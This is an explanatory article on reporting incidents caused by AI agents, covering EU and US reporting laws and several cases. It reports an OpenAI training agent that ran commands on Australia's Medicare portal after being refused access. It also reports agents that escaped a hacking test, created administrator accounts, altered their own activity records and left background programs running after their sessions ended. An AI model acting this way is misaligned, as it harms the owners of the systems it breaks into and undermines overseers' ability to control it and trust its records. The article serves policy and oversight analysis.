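According to those sources, banks are giving their internal agents narrower permissions, separating them from critical systems, and keeping passwords and activity records out of their reach. They are also limiting how long an agent can run and how much work it can do. A time limit is crude but useful because it works even if nobody notices the fault. In OpenAI's tests, agents that could work for longer were more likely to find and use the message board.

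The banks also want a record of which systems an agent used, what it did there and whether a person approved it. They are studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials, because its actions would otherwise look like the employee's. Their reviews of stop commands include ways to find any processes an agent has started. This addresses a problem METR saw in July, when some agents set up background programs to send information to the other agents after their own runs had ended.

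Three sources told Reuters that banks had already tested, strengthened or extended their existing access controls as needed, and one said banks were testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. The stop commands were still under review. Reuters' sources knew of no bank that had suffered such an incident.

A backup also needs to be independent of the fault. If a bank replaces a faulty fraud-detection agent with another that runs on the same model, the replacement may make the same mistake. Older software or a team of employees would be slower, but they could keep checking payments while the bank withdrew the model.

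## Incident reporting rules for AI systems

Banks can tighten their own controls without telling anyone what their agents have done. Laws that require AI companies to report incidents began to apply only in 2025. Most of them require the company that developed the model or system to report, even if another company runs the agent.

### The EU's two sets of deadlines

The EU has two reporting channels with similar deadlines, and secondary sources often mix them up.

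The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

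- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. For an agent, this could include wiping its memory or deleting notes it left for other agents, so an operator should copy both first.

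The other channel is for general-purpose AI models. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable ones to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The deadlines below come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

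| | Article 73 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
| Main recipient | National market surveillance authority | AI Office |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
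| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |
| Later reports | Complete report, with no fixed date | Update every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |

Of the deadlines, the five-day one for cybersecurity breaches matters most for agents, and it appears only in the code. The reporting channels are also easy to confuse. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model reports that system's serious incidents to the AI Office too, instead of to a national authority.

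### What the postponement does to Article 73

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery.

The duty to report under Article 73 formally exists, because the article is outside the postponed chapter. But that chapter contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and until they apply, it's doubtful that any company has a high-risk system to report on. A cautious provider whose product appears in Annex III might report anyway, but the more natural reading is that Article 73 will have very little effect before December 2027.

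The Act also required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template eight weeks late (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft explains which incidents count as serious and how Article 73 fits with reporting duties under other EU laws. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

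The postponement doesn't affect general-purpose models. Their providers have had a duty to report since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

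- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
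- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Only the deception trigger can require a report before anyone suffers harm.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and reports will go to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has its own measure on frontier AI, SB 315.

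### How an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. One agent was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, reports that this agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. On 18 June US time (early 19 June in Australia), it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

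After the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials. The company told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the effect "relatively minor".

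Nobody noticed the case until OpenAI reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency didn't read the email until the next afternoon.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal, 19 June | OpenAI has recorded the incident, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
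| OpenAI has recorded the incident, by 12 August | OpenAI emails Services Australia, 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email arrives, 10 September | Staff read it, 11 September | 35 hours 30 minutes |
| Email arrives, 10 September | Services Australia takes the portal offline, 15 September | 5 days 15 hours |
| Email arrives, 10 September | Prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute learn of the breach, 19 September | 9 days |

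*All dates are Australian.*

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened, and a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident can't shorten that delay. Counted from 12 August, a 15-day deadline would have brought the email forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by almost four weeks. Earlier notice would have been worthwhile because anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it until 15 September. A designated recipient with staff on duty could have saved several more days.

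The government was slow to tell the public too. On 18 September, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. By then the portal had been offline for three days, so secrecy was no longer needed to protect it. Staff were still checking the logs, but that was a weaker reason to wait.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*). Five days later, OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

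### The parliamentary hearing and the review

In early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on AI that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, but had since learned that it is better to notify them even when it has only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reported that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

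In September, ministers said that the agent's visits to three other government sites appeared normal. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents acted in unintended ways.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. On 12 October, the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). These experts could report matters that a company's managers would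 rather investigate further before reporting.

The Australian government ran a separate rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that Australia would require companies to report breaches, under legislation planned for 2027. The recommendation itself, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. As of December 2026, AI companies still decide for themselves whether to tell Australia about an incident like this one.

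The government didn't publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't tell what it concluded about the missed intrusion or the unread email. OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent's actions broke no current law, and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

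The Australian government will also consider making it an offence to develop a model that causes harm if the developer failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. HeadTopics expects some protection for companies that report on time, perhaps because fear of prosecution gives developers a reason to keep quiet.

### Would the existing rules have required a report?

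The table applies each rule to the Medicare case and to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which agents escaped from an internal OpenAI hacking test.

| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No, because the agents weren't a high-risk system on the market | No, for the same reason |
| EU code of practice | Possibly, within 5 days | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Possibly, within 15 days | Almost certainly not |
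| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

Whether the code's reporting deadline applied to the Hugging Face attack depends on which model's involvement counts. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release, and nearly all the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. If GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is enough, and the theft of Hugging Face's data counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's five-day reporting period began around 20 July, when it learned whose systems its agents had entered.

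Under California's law, only the deception trigger could apply, because nobody died or was injured. Agents created administrator accounts, and some altered the records of their own actions. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception probably doesn't apply. But the law also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether that requirement is met. A company that considered the breach embarrassing but contained could decide in good faith that it had nothing to report.

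The Medicare agent entered a government server without permission and wrote a file there. It didn't injure anyone, steal model weights or, as far as anyone has reported, deceive OpenAI. If a human contractor had done the same during a research task, the agency would expect to hear about it at once.

Under these laws, the duty to report depends largely on harm or on a product being on the market. An agent in training can break into someone else's system without meeting either condition. The Australian review's wording would fit both cases much better, because it covers "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". A narrower trigger would be easier to enforce. It would require a developer to report whenever its agent entered another organisation's system without permission, in training, testing or ordinary use.

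### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July

Two weeks after Hugging Face announced its breach, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. The incidents dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models, Mythos 5, released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The case for reporting the package under the EU code is stronger than the case for reporting the Medicare breach, because the package ran on other people's machines. California's law would again require a report only if there had been an injury or a serious deception. If Anthropic discovered the April breach only in July, even a 72-hour deadline would have made little difference.

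Orr told the Australian committee that Anthropic would report misaligned activity there within days of detecting it. How much gets reported would again depend on how thoroughly the company looks, so a rule could require developers to search their test and training logs at set intervals for connections to outside systems, as Consumer Reports wants carmakers to look for crashes.

### What a report on an agent should contain

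A report on a car crash can describe one place and a few seconds, but an agent may work for hours, use several tools and act on something that another agent wrote last week. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from the agent's design and training. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how it notices, interprets, decides or acts, though the paper doesn't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

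Suppose one of the 1,000 hypothetical refund agents starts repaying customers who returned nothing. The developer may have trained it to please customers too readily, which is a system factor. A shared folder may contain a false note about the refund policy, which is a contextual factor. Or the agent may have read the correct policy and confused "ordered" with "returned", which is a cognitive error. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the amount refunded doesn't show which cause is responsible.

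Ezell and colleagues deal with safety incidents, in which an agent harms others. Pustozerova and colleagues deal with security incidents, in which an attacker compromises the agent, and drew on 23 experts to decide what a report should record. Both want the agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and tool use. Pustozerova and colleagues add three things that help trace an attacker:

- everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, since someone may have planted a false entry
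- who passed the task to whom, and whose permissions the agent was using
- the messages between agents, and how the developer intended the agents to work together

The security report also compares what the design allowed with what happened. An agent may have access to 20 tools but use only two, or it may get around a rule that a person must approve large payments.

At first, an operator often can't tell which kind of incident it has. The false refund note could be an honest mistake by another agent or an attack by a customer. The logs therefore have to serve both kinds of inquiry from the start. An adequate report on the refund agent might look like this:

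| Element | Invented entry | What it helps others check |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of actions | 9.02, reads a note in the shared folder. 9.03, reasons that orders over 30 days old qualify. 9.04, makes the first wrong refund | Whether the note came before the mistake |
| Tools and permissions | Could refund up to $200 without approval. Made 412 refunds, all below $200 | Whether the limit worked but was too high |
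| Memory | Saved the false rule at 9.05 and used it again the next day | Whether a restart would remove the fault |
| Links to other agents | A second agent wrote the note, and 14 others have read it | Which other agents need checking |
| Versions | Exact versions of the model, instructions, payment tool and software that connects them | Whether other operators run the same combination |

Versions matter most for a common fault, because another company can compare them with its own list within minutes. But versions aren't always enough, since Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a combination of components can fail even when each one works as intended. Two operators with the same model may then face quite different risks, and the record of how the agents were connected becomes more important than the model's name.

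Both papers are proposals, and neither tested whether investigators find causes sooner when they have all this information. Public accounts of EchoLeak suggest that they would. Researchers showed in 2025 that this attack, a hidden instruction in an email, could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the filters had failed, but not whether Copilot mistook the instruction for a genuine request or recognised it as malicious and followed it anyway. They would have needed Copilot's reasoning and full activity logs to find out.

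### When six months of logs isn't enough

Investigators can read only the logs that a company has kept. The AI Act requires that high-risk systems record events and that the logs be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this rule. It doesn't explicitly require the logs to include tool calls, changes to memory or tasks passed between agents. Six months may also be too short if an attacker works slowly. An attacker could add one harmless-looking note to an agent's memory each month, and when the seventh note caused trouble, the record of the first would be gone.

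The logging rules are also in the postponed chapter of the Act, so the six-month minimum isn't yet binding. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic could arrange for the companies to keep nothing by default.

If OpenAI had kept the Medicare agent's logs for only 30 days, they would have disappeared around 19 July, up to 24 days before the company recorded the breach. If it had kept them for six months, they would have remained available for four months after the discovery. With the same six-month limit, investigators would have had much less time after the 30 July disclosure to examine logs from Anthropic's earliest breach, in April.

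Keeping all records for years would be expensive and would expose users' private data. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep records for a standard period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and store records longer for agents in riskier settings, such as those that can spend a user's money. Extending the period works if someone suspects a problem before it ends. For slow attacks, an operator could also keep a small record of memory changes and tool calls for much longer than the full text of each conversation.

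### What the Agent Incident Registry shows

Until reporting laws produce better data, researchers depend on events that someone chose to make public. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and news reports. It found 602 candidates disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026, which came to 487 records after merging 115 duplicates.

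Each record needed a source that the researchers could retrieve and an exact quotation supporting it. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked such support. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked all of them. The second person could see the first's choices, so the check would catch slips but is little evidence of whether two people working separately would agree.

The registry separates real harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a company's live database. That counts as real harm because someone lost data. EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

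| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw or threat that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Real harm therefore occurred in 38 per cent of the records. That percentage depends heavily on how many flaws and demonstrations security researchers publish. Without those records, it would be 89 per cent, even though the agents would be no more dangerous.

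Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the registry because the number of times agents ran without trouble is unknown. An agent itself acted in 380 of the records, and 124 of those involved real harm. If those 124 came from a million runs, agents caused harm about once in 8,000 runs. If they came from a billion, it was about once in eight million. The number of undisclosed harmful events is also unknown. Crash counts without mileage can't be turned into a rate either, but a regulator can ask a robotaxi company how far its cars drove.

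The size of an event doesn't affect the count. A campaign with thousands of victims is one record, so the attack on Hugging Face by roughly 700 agents would also be one.

The gap in recorded harm between AI assistants and autonomous agents is poor evidence that autonomy is dangerous. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 8 per cent of those involving simple assistants and 54 per cent of those involving fully autonomous agents. But most of the assistant records are of flaws and demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the figures were 42 per cent for assistants and 45 per cent for fully autonomous systems. Some of the groups behind that adjustment contain only one or two records, so it can't show that autonomy is harmless.

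The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. None of those cases covers an agent that does damage without an attacker, yet the registry has 92 such failures. The Medicare agent wasn't following an attacker's instructions either, but its breach went unnoticed in OpenAI's own logs for weeks and became public too late to be included in the registry.

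Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. They published the rules behind their choices so others can check them.

### Duplicate reports, leaked secrets and trivial filings

Companies could have to report the same incident under several laws. If an agent disrupted a hospital in the EU, the agent's developer, the hospital and a device manufacturer might each owe a report to a different authority. Article 73 of the AI Act reduces the overlap for providers of some high-risk systems who already have equivalent reporting duties. Under the Act, they need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

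Some duplicate reporting is useful. In July, prompt reports from Hugging Face and OpenAI to the same authority could have connected their separate investigations sooner. About one in five of the registry's candidates was a duplicate, but its curator could still review every match by hand. A shared incident number would make that review easier.

Leaks are a more serious danger. OpenAI's email about Medicare described a flaw that Services Australia hadn't yet repaired, so publishing the email that day would have helped attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues add that someone might attack a company just to force it to reveal secrets in its report. Their list of useful evidence also includes the tokens that an agent used to log in. A report should identify each token without reproducing it, or anyone who obtained the report could use the token.

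They suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of a written account, which may contain private details. But categories alone would leave out much of what other operators need, such as the false note that misled the refund agent. It would be better to give the authority a full account and other operators an edited one. Ezell and colleagues similarly propose including edited logs in the report and giving complete logs to investigators who ask for them.

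If the trigger for reporting is too broad, the authority will likely receive many trivial reports. Developers run billions of training and evaluation tasks, and agents often do something slightly different from what the developers intended. If one run in 10,000 counted as "misaligned behaviour", a billion runs would produce 100,000 reports, and the authority would struggle to find the serious ones.

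Unauthorised access to another organisation's systems is much rarer. By October, OpenAI had notified a little over 100 organisations of incidents found in its review of billions of runs. Writing 100 reports at 20 hours each would take 2,000 hours, or about one employee's working year. OpenAI was already spending more than $500,000 a day on the review.
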